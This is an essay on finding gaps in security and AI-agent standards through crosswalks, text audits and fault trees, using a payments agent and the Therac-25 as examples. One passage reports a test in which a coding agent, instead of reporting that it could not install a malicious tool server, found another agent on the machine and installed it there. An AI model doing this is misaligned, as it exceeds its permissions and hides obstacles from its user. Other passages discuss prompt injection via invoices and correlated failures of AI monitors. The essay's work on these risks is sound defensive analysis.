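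An earlier version of OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, with 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks, included a summary grid with one cell for each combination of a framework and a vulnerability list. All 60 cells have a tick. Each tick appears to mean only that somebody has written a file matching the two, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that every framework covers every list and that there are no gaps.

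ASI03, identity and privilege abuse, is the risk that someone exploits the permissions an agent holds. It is a good risk to follow because it concerns the payments agent's credentials. In its guide to the files, OWASP places "non-human identities", such as the accounts that agents use, under control A.8.2 of the security standard ISO 27001. That control requires the organisation to restrict and manage privileged access rights, the kind an administrator has.

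This is a sensible match. An agent that can pay suppliers is a lot like an employee with access to the bank account, and the organisation should decide who gets such access, review it, and remove it when it is no longer needed. But ASI03 includes problems that employees don't usually cause. LatticeFlow AI's own table for the same risk mentions credentials that stay in an agent's memory, agents that exploit the trust of other agents, and permissions that were valid when the system checked them but not when the agent used them. A company could manage its privileged accounts perfectly under A.8.2 without ever considering an agent's memory. The control and the safeguards that ASI03 calls for therefore intersect, in the terms of IR 8477.

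One of the four controls that LatticeFlow AI lists for ASI03 fits agents more closely than the others. It gives each agent short-lived credentials limited to its task. The wholesaler could claim that its 60-minute credentials match this control. The match is good for theft, because a stolen credential would soon be useless, but poor for runaway payments, because a faulty agent could keep making them for up to an hour.

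A written verdict would make matches like these easier to question, because readers would have a specific claim to dispute. OWASP's *General controls* gives one for some of its entries. Under a control on AI governance, it lists the management standard ISO 42001, comments that the standard "covers this control fully", and explains that ISO 42001 deals with governance, whereas another standard deals with engineering.

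OWASP invites companies to select the frameworks they use and get a coverage score within 60 seconds. Companies can upload results from testing tools to check the score, and they probably should, because without those results it can reflect only what the frameworks contain, not what the company has done to implement them.

### What crosswalks do well

Crosswalks are good at finding topics that a catalogue leaves out entirely. OWASP has published a two-way table between its ten agent risks and AIUC-1, a standard against which companies can have AI agents certified. The comparison produced eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements, including agents' identities and ways to contain an agent while it is running. Somebody revising AIUC-1 could start from that list. A crosswalk would also have caught the lack of change management in the January version of Singapore's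 framework, if the list of threats had included a faulty update.

Crosswalks are also good for finding duplicated work. If a company must follow three standards that each require a yearly review of accounts, a control-to-control table lets it do one review instead of three. Scarfone and colleagues add that mapping tends to expose ambiguous wording and uneven levels of detail in the documents, and they ask mappers to report these problems to the people who write the next version. They also suggest examining the pairs in the opposite direction, which sometimes turns up relationships missed the first time.

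Crosswalks are also repeatable. When a standard changes, someone can redo only the affected rows, and a second team can check the first team's judgements. A crosswalk is the obvious first step for a company with a small budget and several long standards to compare.

### "Out of scope"

Threats can also drop out of a crosswalk before anybody looks for a match. Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, tested whether a company could send security controls to all its programmers by building them into the *harness*, the software that surrounds a model and turns it into an agent. The study concerned coding agents on a single developer's computer. Its table matches OWASP's ten agent risks to four kinds of control:

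- content protection, which filters out malicious text
- skill scanning, which checks the add-on instructions that an agent installs
- tool selection, which blocks certain commands
- sandboxing, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach

Five of the ten risks have at least one control. The other five have none, and the table marks them "Out of Scope". Coverage is 50% if those five are counted and 100% if they are excluded.

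Gore gives a reason for each exclusion, and the reasons are mostly fair for that setting. One is that a lone researcher can't reliably test whether an agent would trick them. Another concerns ASI08, cascading failures, in which one fault spreads through connected systems. Gore excludes it partly because a circuit breaker, a device that halts an automated process when something goes wrong, isn't relevant to an agent on one programmer's machine. The wholesaler's agent does need a circuit breaker, so if the wholesaler copied the table, it would leave out the row most relevant to its own problem.

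Even in the original setting, one assumption soon failed. Gore had excluded insecure communication between agents because the set-up had only one agent. In one test, Gore asked an agent without the added controls to install a malicious tool server (tool servers are programs that provide tools to agents). The agent's harness didn't support such servers, but instead of reporting this, the agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code, a different coding agent, and installed the malicious server there.

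The two agents never exchanged a message, so this wasn't quite the excluded risk, but they were on the same computer and one had just compromised the other. Gore notes that a sandbox would have prevented it, and the table includes sandboxing under other risks. The omission would therefore have done no harm in a company that had adopted all the controls, but a company that had picked them row by row might not have had a sandbox.

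The study also tested the controls in its crosswalk, which is rare. For ASI01, in which an attacker hijacks the agent's goal, the crosswalk lists content protection and skill scanning. Content protection triggered in only one of the nine tests aimed at it, and it didn't improve the score of either commercial agent. Content protection also wrongly flagged the skill scanner as an attack and broke it. A crosswalk has no place to record that one control interferes with another.

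Gore left content protection out of the finished harness. The ASI01 row still lists skill scanning, but a skill scanner doesn't inspect ordinary documents and web pages. The finished harness passed all 14 tests in the categories that still had a control, and scored the equivalent of 4 out of 9 in the category that had lost one. Gore reports an overall score of 78.3% and an "adjusted" score of 100% for the categories with controls. The adjusted score is relevant to Gore's research question of whether controls still work after being distributed this way, but someone deciding whether the harness is safe to use would want the overall score.

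### The payments agent

The wholesaler's auditor could build a threat-to-control crosswalk in a morning. This one covers faults and the agent's own mistakes as well as attacks.

| Threat | Matching sections |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the agent's credentials. | Access, tool permissions |
| A criminal forges an invoice with a new account number. | Tool permissions, human approval |
| Hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to use another tool. | Tool permissions |
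| The agent reads totals from the wrong line. | Monitoring, incident response |
| A software fault makes the agent pay invoices twice. | Monitoring, incident response |
| A new version of the agent makes more mistakes. | Change management, monitoring |

Every threat matches at least one section, every section matches at least one threat, and the matches are reasonable. If each match scores 2, coverage is 100% at a threshold of 2. But the agent can still make 400 wrong payments before it stops, five times as many as the firm can bear.

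A more careful judge wouldn't necessarily help, because each cell of the table covers only one threat and one control. A judge can correctly record that monitoring helps when the agent misreads totals, but no cell covers the sum of three time limits from three different sections, which is where the problem lies. The table also has no cell for the missing duty to stop the agent from getting new credentials, because only controls already in the standard have columns.

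The auditor might suspect a problem and add the hazard itself as a row: "The agent keeps making wrong payments for more than 20 minutes." Monitoring, incident response and access would all match, because all three are meant to shorten such an episode. The new row would have more ticks than any other in the table. To find the problem, the auditor would have to look up the three limits and add them together, which is a different kind of analysis.

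IR 8477 might partly help the auditor, because it allows mappings between items in the same document. One of the relationships it defines is *precedes*, for a control that must be in place before another can be applied. The wholesaler's six requirements make only 15 pairs, so the auditor could check them all. The alert clearly precedes the response. If the auditor asked what has to precede the expiry of the agent's last credential, they might well notice that nobody has to block the next credential.

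This would be slow for a large catalogue, since 1,000 controls make almost 500,000 pairs. It would also miss the 100 minutes, because "precedes" records the order of two controls, not how long either takes.

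## What have audits of published standards found?

A crosswalk compares a catalogue with another list. An auditor can also work from the catalogue alone, reading it line by line and asking what could still go wrong at an organisation that complied fully. This can take months, compared with a morning for a crosswalk, and the result depends a good deal on the auditor.

Researchers have audited three American security standards and three AI governance documents in this way. Another team scored 16 frameworks against a list of 193 threats to multi-agent AI systems. All of these audits found many gaps, but some of the published percentages mean much less than they seem to.

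### Three American standards

The method comes from Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, in *Compliance Cautions* (2020). They chose three standards that affect nearly everyone in the United States:

- Publication 1075 from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for government agencies that hold federal tax records
- PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard for anyone who handles card data
- CIP 007-6, one of a family of standards for the electricity grid from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC)

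The researchers assumed that an organisation complied perfectly with a standard and did nothing beyond it. NIST has objected that nobody meant such standards to serve as checklists, but all four compliance experts who helped with the study had seen auditors use them that way.

Six researchers, with an average of 14 years in digital security, first read the tax standard separately. At agreed points, each logged the exact phrases that worried them and explained why. The others then recorded whether they had found the same problem and whether they agreed with the concern. They kept a concern only if all six agreed. Smaller groups read the other two standards in the same way.

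| Standard | Controls | Concerns | Checked by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax (IRS 1075) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Cards (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid (CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The researchers counted anything in the text that could lead to less than ideal security as a "concern", so a concern was not necessarily a hazard that no safeguard covers. They rated 60 of the 148 concerns as low risk and 28 as high or extremely high risk.

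Stevens and colleagues judged the grid standard the strongest of the three, partly because it has the fewest concerns. But it is also by far the shortest, and it has about 27 concerns per 100 controls, compared with 26 for the tax standard and 5 for the card standard. These rates are rough because controls vary in size, but they don't support ranking the grid standard first.

The readers agreed well. Stevens and colleagues explain in *How to Hack Compliance* (2020), a companion paper on their methods, that they used Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for luck much as kappa does:

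α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement between readers was 0.82 for the tax standard and 0.80 for each of the others, where about 0.8 counts as high. The figure measures only whether readers flagged the same controls, so two readers who flagged a control for different reasons would still count as agreeing.

### What the experts confirmed

Four outside experts checked a sample of 49 concerns, weighted towards the most serious. A concern counted as confirmed if an expert had seen the problem or its consequences in practice. Overall, the experts confirmed 36 concerns and rejected 3. This was strong support for the concerns about the tax and card standards, where they confirmed 35 of 40, but not for those about the grid standard, where they confirmed 1 of 9.

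The grid expert had helped write NERC's standards and might have been inclined to defend them. But the expert also knew the other CIP standards and pointed out that CIP 007-6, which the researchers had mostly read on its own, relies heavily on them.

The two rejections for the tax standard are odd in a different way, because they relied on one city's practices. The experts worked for New York City's cybersecurity agency. They rejected a concern about the names of taxpayers' relatives because the city always encrypts whole tax records, and one about background checks because the city collects personnel records from everywhere a candidate has lived or worked. Stevens and colleagues note that the standard requires neither practice. The city is safe on these points, but an agency that did only what the standard required might not be. One expert admitted finding it hard to imagine the standard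 "followed as written and nothing else".

Each expert saw only one standard, and a single person supplied all 18 confirmations for the card standard. The sample also left out most of the milder concerns, so the rate of 36 out of 49 can't be applied to all 148.

### Four root causes

The researchers sorted every concern by its cause.

An *under-defined process* leaves out details that people need to carry it out securely. This was the most common cause, with 76 concerns. For example, the card standard requires companies to correct weaknesses that a mock attack exposes, but it sets no deadline and doesn't assign anyone to do it.

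There were 45 *data vulnerabilities*, meaning problems that would lead to a breach or expose sensitive information. For example, the tax standard describes how to restore a system from backup after an attack but doesn't require anyone to check the backup first, so technicians could follow the procedure correctly and still reinstall the attacker's software.

An *ambiguous specification* can be read in more than one way, and some of the readings are unsafe. There were 24. One requires a policy to be reviewed after any "significant change" but doesn't define "significant". Another, in the card standard, requires companies to correct weaknesses that a mock attack exposes, but doesn't specify how soon or who should do it.

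The remaining 3 were *unenforceable controls*. One of them extended office rules on badges and guards to people who handle tax records at home.

These causes only partly match the five defects in a catalogue. An under-defined process might be a missing control, a vague one, or one side of a hand-off gap. None of the causes covers a hazard that falls between two sections, which is understandable because the researchers logged each concern against a particular phrase.

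### Who does it, and by when?

Hand-off gaps appear in the findings, but only piecemeal. The grid standard did not state who was responsible for the action in any of the 21 concerns. Stevens and colleagues blame much of this on the passive voice. The tax standard, for example, says that the access policy must be reviewed every three years without saying by whom, so someone in recruitment with no security training could do the review.

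The grid expert confirmed that this causes trouble and cited Duke Energy, which NERC fined $10 million for 127 violations between 2015 and 2018. NERC listed confusion over who owned which tasks among the main problems. The case suggests that people are more likely to miss a duty when the text doesn't assign it, but it doesn't prove a gap in the rules, because Duke Energy broke them.

The other weak point was missing deadlines, which came up in ten of the concerns about the card standard. Auditors told the researchers that companies often put off repairs until just before the next inspection, which a rule without a deadline allows.

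The one grid concern that the expert confirmed is similar to the wholesaler's 100 minutes. CIP 007-6 requires facilities to keep 90 days of logs, but an intruder may go unnoticed for years. By the time investigators need the early logs, the facility may have deleted them in compliance with the standard. The researchers found this problem by comparing the 90 days with how long an intruder can go unnoticed, which CIP 007-6 doesn't mention.

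*The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, drawn from interviews with 22 auditors, consultants, standard writers and utility staff who work under the grid rules. One interviewee explained that a utility has an hour to report a compromise after determining that one has occurred, but that many utilities have nobody watching alerts around the clock. If the hour starts only when somebody recognises the break-in, a utility could report it a week after it happened and still meet the deadline.

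All 22 also said that the rules on which incidents to report were unclear. Utilities must report attempts to compromise their systems, and one interviewee counted hundreds or thousands of possible attempts a day. A utility can report large numbers of failed logins or almost nothing, and use the wording of the rules to justify either choice.

### Gaps that later pages fill

Reading a standard one section at a time can also lead readers to suspect gaps that don't exist. The researchers dropped 15 suspected problems in the tax standard, 11 of them because later sections supplied the details that had seemed to be missing. Those 11 made up about one in nine of the 96 suspected problems.

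The mistake is easy to make in a 180-page document. A reader of the nursery inspectors' list might finish the chapter on staffing, conclude that no rule requires anyone to lock the front door, and then find that rule 20 pages later in the chapter on buildings.

The researchers deliberately ignored other standards that an organisation might also have to follow. This keeps the audit manageable, but it means that a "gap" in CIP 007-6 may be covered by another CIP standard. Their most serious grid concern was that no rule required utilities to test software updates away from the live system. They searched the other CIP standards for such a rule and found none, which makes this finding stronger than the others. It would make sense to do the same for every serious concern before publishing it.

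The researchers discarded the other four problems because they couldn't agree on them, and all four involved ambiguous passages. If six specialists can't agree on what a passage means, it is probably ambiguous, so requiring everyone to agree excluded some good evidence of ambiguity. Stevens and colleagues explain in the companion paper that they had no time to settle disputes, and suggest that later teams mediate or bring in an outsider.

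### More precise rules

Stevens and colleagues recommend rules in the active voice, with named owners and fixed deadlines. Such rules would have removed many of the concerns they found. But 16 of the 22 people Sahin and colleagues interviewed warned that detailed rules become insecure if nobody updates them. For instance, the grid standard specifies the length and mix of characters in passwords, and one interviewee said that this rules out the long, simple passphrases that many specialists now prefer. Writing a new grid standard can take two to four years.

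Vague rules also caused trouble, especially for small utilities without the staff to design their own safeguards. Sahin and colleagues propose a compromise in which the standard sets the outcome and offers an optional list of steps that would achieve it. A small utility could follow the steps, while a large one could choose its own methods. This seems sensible for things like passwords, but less obviously suitable for hand-offs, where two teams need to agree on the same number.

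Auditors also need someone to receive their corrections. Stevens and colleagues tried nine times over three months to reach the IRS and got only automated replies. The card industry was more responsive and had already changed one section in the next version of its standard. NIST also offered to use the findings, which was appropriate because the section with nearly half of the concerns found in the tax standard came from old versions of SP 800-53. NIST was already revising its catalogue to reduce ambiguity and clarify responsibilities.

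### A percentage of what?

Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, applied the same method to AI. Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read three documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and data protection toolkit from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, the European Union's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Four experts checked a selection of their findings. The readers agreed closely, with alphas from 0.84 to 0.90, and ended up with 136 concerns.

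Madhavan and colleagues then turned the concerns into scores. Each concern gets a risk score, which is its probability (1 to 5) multiplied by its severity (1 to 4). Four measures build on this:

- The *Risk Severity Index* is the average risk score.
- The *Root Cause Vulnerability Score* is the share of the total risk score that comes from one root cause.
- The *Attack Vector Potential Index* multiplies each root cause's share of the concerns by its share of the total risk score, and adds up the results.
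- The *Compliance-Security Gap Percentage* is the share of concerns with a rating of high or extremely high.

The last of these underlies the study's most striking claim, that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. The researchers listed 78 faults in the framework and considered 54 of them serious, which gives the 69.23%. All 78 were unaddressed by definition, and the list left out anything NIST handled well, so the figure doesn't mean that NIST dealt with the other 31% or so of risks.

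The measure can therefore worsen when a document improves. If NIST corrected only the 24 less serious faults, its "gap" would rise from 69% to 100%.

The figures also conflict with the study's own risk ratings:

| Document | Concerns | High or extremely high | Share | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

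The counts come from the detailed chapter on each document because a summary table in the paper swaps the NIST and ALTAI rows. The published percentages put the ICO toolkit well behind NIST's framework, but the counts are about the same for all three documents. The difference may come from the two calculations using different cut-offs for "high". The paper's closing discussion gives another figure for NIST, 56.41%.

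The other measures have similar problems. The Attack Vector Potential Index measures how far a document's concerns are concentrated in one root cause, and contains no information about attacks. Squaring each root cause's share of the concerns and adding up the squares gives exactly the published scores, which are 0.51 for ALTAI, 0.30 for the ICO and 0.29 for NIST. Madhavan and colleagues conclude from these scores that ALTAI is the most exposed to attack, but it scores highest because 19 of its 28 concerns are under-defined processes. A document with a single trivial fault would score 1, the worst possible.

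They also report an average Root Cause Vulnerability Score of 0.33 for ALTAI and 0.25 for the others, and interpret the higher figure as a sign of concentrated weakness. But the scores are shares of a total, so they add up to 1 and their average depends only on the number of root causes, which was three for ALTAI and four for the others.

The list of concerns is more useful than the scores, because readers can check each item against the text. For example, NIST refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and the ICO suggests mapping how data moves through a system but doesn't require it. The incidents listed beside the concerns are weaker evidence. The breach at the health insurer Anthem in 2015 and the leak at Cloudflare in 2017 happened before NIST published its framework in 2023, so neither shows what happens to an organisation that follows it.

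The three documents deal with general risk management, data protection, and trustworthy AI, and none is a security standard. Madhavan and colleagues accept this and say they are criticizing the habit of relying on such documents for security. Their warning is fair for a company with nothing else in place, but it has little bearing on SP 800-53, which contains detailed security controls, or on the newer catalogues for agents.

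### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) starts from threats rather than the documents' wording. It scores 16 frameworks on 193 threats in nine categories, using a three-point scale on which 2 or more counts as coverage.

OWASP's agentic guidance came first, with 126 of the 193 threats (65.3%). Only 28 of those, or 14.5% of all 193, got the top score.

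A score of 2 can reflect little technical guidance. The AI accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office scored 2 on 79 threats, a coverage of 40.9%, although Nguyen and colleagues say that it provides "no specific technical controls". It usefully asks agencies to plan for risks, supervise their systems and keep records, but it does not explain, for example, how to stop one agent from impersonating another. Its coverage at the top score is zero.

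Together, the 16 frameworks cover 188 of the 193 threats, or 97%. The five that none of them covers are among the 67 that OWASP missed, where the weak spots include attacks on graphics processors and on agents that keep learning while in use. But the 97% figure counts a general duty in one framework the same as a detailed control in another, and nobody has checked whether the duties fit together.

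Nguyen and colleagues write in the abstract that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category", which can't be right as it stands. If OWASP covered no more than half of the threats in each category, it would cover at most 96 threats, half of the whole list. It covers 126, so it must cover a majority in at least one category. The statement could be true of the top score or of average scores. The abstract gives 2 as the minimum they expected, and OWASP's average is about 1.8 if the scale runs from 1 to 3.

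*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), by another team, covers agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. It compares 12 defences against its own list of threats and gives its OWASP entry 17% coverage. That figure and the 65.3% could both be reasonable, because the threats are different and the entry may refer to different OWASP guidance. Two other defences have a mark in all seven threat categories but an overall coverage of only 30%.

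### Threats written by a model

Nguyen and colleagues produced their list mostly with generative AI. They wrote 86 chapters describing how multi-agent systems work, then prompted a model to look for threats in each component and connection. This gave about 1,700 candidate threats, which they organised into the 193 main items.

A model can go through every component, where a person might get bored, and some of its suggestions are good. One entry describes approvals that go through automatically if nobody answers in time. An attacker could submit a request on a Friday evening with a two-hour limit and have it approved long before Monday. The entry also covers reviews shared among several people, each of whom may assume that another will catch the problem. The wholesaler could check for this hand-off gap in an afternoon.

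The weaknesses come from the same source. The prompts required the model to explain why each threat was different from those facing a single agent, and a language model can nearly always come up with an explanation. Many entries are ordinary computing problems, such as a shared database password, with a sentence on why having several agents makes them worse. Some entries overlap. Two under different main headings both warn, in almost the same words, that a program may run tools invisibly when a user accepts a suggestion. Each overlap gives one problem extra weight in the coverage score.

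A few entries contain invented evidence. One describes a hypothetical multinational whose customers rate its service 7.8 out of 10 if they dealt with one group of agents and 6.2 if they dealt with several. The entry then uses these made-up scores to show that the threat is real.

Careful review could remove most of this. The abstract mentions validation by domain experts, but in the description of the method, one certified professional does the first review. At five minutes per threat, reviewing 1,700 threats would take that person about 140 hours.

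A shorter list may be more useful for finding gaps. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) proposes a handful of additions to OWASP's guide, based on published research. One covers confusion in an agent that receives messages from several others with different roles. Another covers agents' factual errors, which OWASP's guide treats as isolated events even though a second agent might accept the first one's error and pass it on. OWASP could act on either suggestion without agreeing on a coverage score.

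### What readers of a text can establish

Anyone can verify some findings just by reading the standard, for example that it sets no deadline for a repair. Whether a missing deadline leaves a hazard uncovered depends on the rest of the standard and on any others that apply.

It is much harder to show that nothing is missing. Neither Stevens and colleagues nor Madhavan and colleagues set out to measure how many problems their readers had overlooked. The grid expert volunteered two such problems. Small power producers have to follow fewer of NERC's rules, and attackers can identify these sites from public information. NERC also fines utilities for faults they report themselves, so a utility that looks harder for weaknesses may be worse off. Both problems come from the way the rules work as a whole, so a reader looking for faulty phrases would have trouble finding them.

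The text of a standard doesn't show why a gap exists. One person who had helped to draft grid standards told Sahin and colleagues that some members came to the meetings just to keep low-impact sites out of the rules. A researcher could report that exemption as an oversight when some members had deliberately argued for it.

Readers aren't especially good at judging how likely a problem is. For the tax and grid standards, the researchers rated the problems as significantly more likely than the experts did. The experts' knowledge of other safeguards probably explains some of the difference, but the researchers had no incident figures to settle it.

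The wholesaler's standard would do quite well in a line-by-line audit. Most of its requirements are specific, its three time limits are in minutes, and every section has an owner. A good reader would ask what "respond" means and what the accounts staff should check before they approve a payment. But the usual remedy for a slow response is to add a deadline, and the standard already has three. The reader would have to start with the run of wrong payments and work backwards through every safeguard meant to stop it to notice that the three limits add up to 100 minutes.

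## How do fault trees reveal missing safeguards?

By the mid-1960s, engineers in American aerospace and missile programmes were widely using fault trees to trace an unwanted event back to its causes. The team studying the Minuteman nuclear missile found that just three trees, including one for accidental ignition of the motor, covered the whole missile. The nuclear industry took up the method after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote the *Fault Tree Handbook* for the US nuclear regulator, and Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) updated it for NASA in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*.

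### How to draw a tree

The analyst writes the unwanted event, or *top event*, at the top of the page. Its immediate causes go below it, then their causes, and so on down to *basic events*, which the analyst doesn't break down further. A *gate* joins each event to the causes beneath it. With an AND gate, the event happens only if all the causes happen, while with an OR gate, any one of them is enough.

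The main advice from Stamatelatos and colleagues is to "think small" by tracing a failure back one step at a time, which makes it harder to skip a cause. If no water comes out of a tap, the analyst should start with the two immediate possibilities, that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it, rather than jump to a burst water main. If no water is reaching the tap, either the next valve back is shut or no water is reaching that valve.

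For the nursery, the top event might be that a child is alone on the pavement. This needs an unwatched child and an open front door. The door is open if the spring is broken or a delivery driver has propped it:

child on pavement = unwatched AND (broken spring OR propped door)

The top event can therefore happen in two ways: a child is unwatched and the spring is broken, or a child is unwatched and the door is propped open. Each is a *minimal cut set*, a smallest combination of causes that is enough to produce the top event. A *minimal path set* is a smallest set of causes whose prevention guarantees that the top event won't happen. To prevent it, the nursery can either watch every child, or both maintain the spring and stop people propping the door open.

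Probabilities multiply under an AND gate if the causes are independent. Under an OR gate they roughly add, although adding double-counts the occasions when both causes happen. Suppose a child slips out of sight on 1 day in 100, the spring is broken on 2 days in 100, and somebody props the door open on 3 days in 100. The door is then open on about 5 days in 100, and the top event has a chance of 0.01 × 0.05, or about 1 day in 2,000.

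### Attack trees

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, adapted fault trees to deliberate attacks in *Attack Trees* (1999). The attacker's goal, such as opening a safe, goes at the top, and the ways to achieve it go below. In an example from *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025), one way to steal a PIN requires the thief both to intercept transactions and to exploit weak encryption, so an AND gate joins those two steps.

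Unlike a spring, which breaks at random, a burglar looks for the easiest way in. Analysts therefore often label the steps of an attack tree with the money, time or skill they require instead of a probability. For an AI agent, it makes sense to put attacks and accidents in one tree, because a forged invoice and a misread invoice can both lead to a wrong payment.

### The gap check

A cut set needs all its causes, so preventing any one of them blocks it. This gives a simple check for missing safeguards:

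1. List the minimal cut sets.
2. Beside each cause, write the control that addresses it, if there is one.
3. Flag every cut set in which no cause has a control.

*Trust a Few* (2026) explains that choosing defences to counter every attack in a tree is what mathematicians call a hitting-set problem. Analysts can solve a small tree by hand. Some large trees have more than a million minimal cut sets, so analysts use software and usually drop the least likely sets.

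In the wholesaler's fault tree, the top event is a wrong payment leaving the bank. For this to happen, the agent must propose the payment, and both human approval and monitoring must fail to stop it.

To stay small, this tree includes only one threat, which is the agent reading a total from the wrong line. Monitoring can fail because no alert goes out or because the payment leaves despite an alert, so "monitoring misses it" would be too narrow a label. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of failed runs by AI agents, found that in 31% of the runs a deviation was flagged but not corrected. Approval can also fail in two ways, because nobody has to look at payments of £10,000 or less and a reviewer may approve a larger payment that is wrong.

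| | Cause | Control in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| W | The agent reads the total from the wrong line. | None |
| S | The payment is £10,000 or less, so nobody has to approve it. | None |
| A | The payment is larger, but the approver misses the error. | Human approval |
| N | No alert goes out. | Monitoring |
| L | An alert goes out, but the payment leaves anyway. | None |

With × for AND and + for OR, the top event is W × (S + A) × (N + L). Multiplying out the brackets gives four cut sets:

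| Minimal cut set | Causes with a control |
|---|---|
| W, S, N | N |
| W, S, L | None |
| W, A, N | A and N |
| W, A, L | A |

The second row shows a hand-off gap. The agent misreads a small invoice, and the payment still goes through even though the alert goes out on time. The product team must raise the alert and the cybersecurity team must respond to it, but neither has to hold the payment. The crosswalk did not reveal this gap because monitoring and incident response both matched the threat. In the last row, protection depends entirely on one member of the accounts staff.

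Requiring monitoring to clear each payment before it leaves would deal with L, and so improve both rows. The path sets lead to the same repair. The firm can prevent W, or both S and A, or both N and L. The standard has a control for only one cause in each pair, so it doesn't complete any path set.

The second step of the check still depends on judgement. "Human approval" beside A means only that a person has to look at the payment, and people sometimes miss problems.

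### When both checks miss the same error

Suppose the wholesaler adopts the new rule, and the approver and the monitor each miss 10% of wrong payments. A wrong payment above £10,000 gets through only if both miss it. The 10% figure and the others in this calculation are invented.

If the two checks fail independently, the chance that both miss is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Out of 1,000 wrong payments, the approver misses 100, and the monitor misses 10 of those.

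But the approver and the monitor may both work from a summary of the invoice written by the same model. If the summary gives the wrong total, neither has much chance of noticing. Suppose a fifth of each check's failures come from bad summaries:

- Bad summaries account for 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so 20 of the 1,000 wrong payments get past both checks together.
- That leaves 980. Each check misses 8% of these through mistakes of its own, and both miss 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 of them, or about 6 payments.
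- The total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08² ≈ 0.026, or about 26 payments in 1,000.

The shared summary makes the result 2.6 times as bad. Training the approver would help very little, because 20 wrong payments would get through even if neither check made a mistake of its own. A third check based on the same summary wouldn't stop those 20 either. Having the approver look at the original invoice would work better.

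Engineers call the fraction of failures that are shared the *beta factor*. Even a small one can matter. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three parts that each fail once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, all three parts fail together once in a billion times. If just 1% of failures are shared, all three fail together about once in 100,000 times.

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives a usual range of about 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment and uses 20%, the fifth assumed here, for parts that are poorly separated. The share may be much higher for AI systems. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) takes an earlier finding that nine AI judges were worth only about two independent ones, and calculates a beta factor of about 0.46 if each judge misses 10% of errors. At that level, about 49 of the wholesaler's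 1,000 wrong payments would get through. The wholesaler's approver is a person, though, and might notice an error such as a £90,000 bill for paper bags.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often two agents fail on the same mission. Two agents running on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If the failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. In some tests one agent handed its work to the other, which could explain part of the excess. But agents from different vendors working in parallel also tended to fail together, though less strongly.

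*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three AI reviewers that decide by majority vote. The vote failed on at most 1.3% of unsafe tasks in normal conditions, and on 82% to more than 99% when the reviewers shared a fault. The simulation introduced the faults deliberately, so these figures measure the damage from a shared fault, not how often one occurs.

When failures tend to happen together, a pair of safeguards where either one is enough becomes less reliable, but a chain of tasks that all have to succeed becomes more reliable. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers two steps that each fail 5% of the time. The correlation it measured raises the chance that both fail from 0.25% to about 1.7%, but lowers the chance that at least one fails from 9.75% to about 8.3%.

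### The Therac-25

These calculations need failure rates, and there may be no good way to get them for software. The best-known warning is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL).

AECL drew up a fault tree for the Therac-25 in March 1983. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, report that it gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 in a billion. AECL justified neither number. It left out any errors remaining in the software, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, and apparently counted only hardware faults and random disturbances.

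Hospitals installed eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and some died. After the second accident AECL blamed a faulty switch, changed the design, and announced an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", although it admitted it couldn't be sure of the cause. Four more overdoses followed. Leveson and Turner found that errors in the timing of the software's tasks played an important part in the accidents.

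Stamatelatos and colleagues call a top-event probability of one in a billion or lower "fictitious". Such a low figure generally means that the analyst has overlooked a more likely way for the event to happen. In the 1960s, by contrast, an early NASA estimate of the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back was so discouraging that the agency stopped making such calculations until after the Challenger disaster in 1986.

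AECL's later safety analysis used a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for every kind of software event. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, compares this to assuming that every part of a car fails equally often. An estimated failure rate for a language model is probably even harder to defend. The wholesaler could measure how often its agent misreads this month's invoices, but the figure might be wrong as soon as a supplier changed its invoice layout or the model's maker released an update.

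AECL's analysts reasonably replied that even with doubtful numbers, a fault tree still identifies the single failures and combinations of failures that lead to an accident. The sidebar and the 1983 tree both support this. That tree already included "Computer selects wrong energy" under an OR gate, so that event alone was enough to produce the wrong energy. Its tiny probability made it look negligible. Someone who ignored the numbers and checked for gaps might well have asked what would protect the patient if the computer was wrong.

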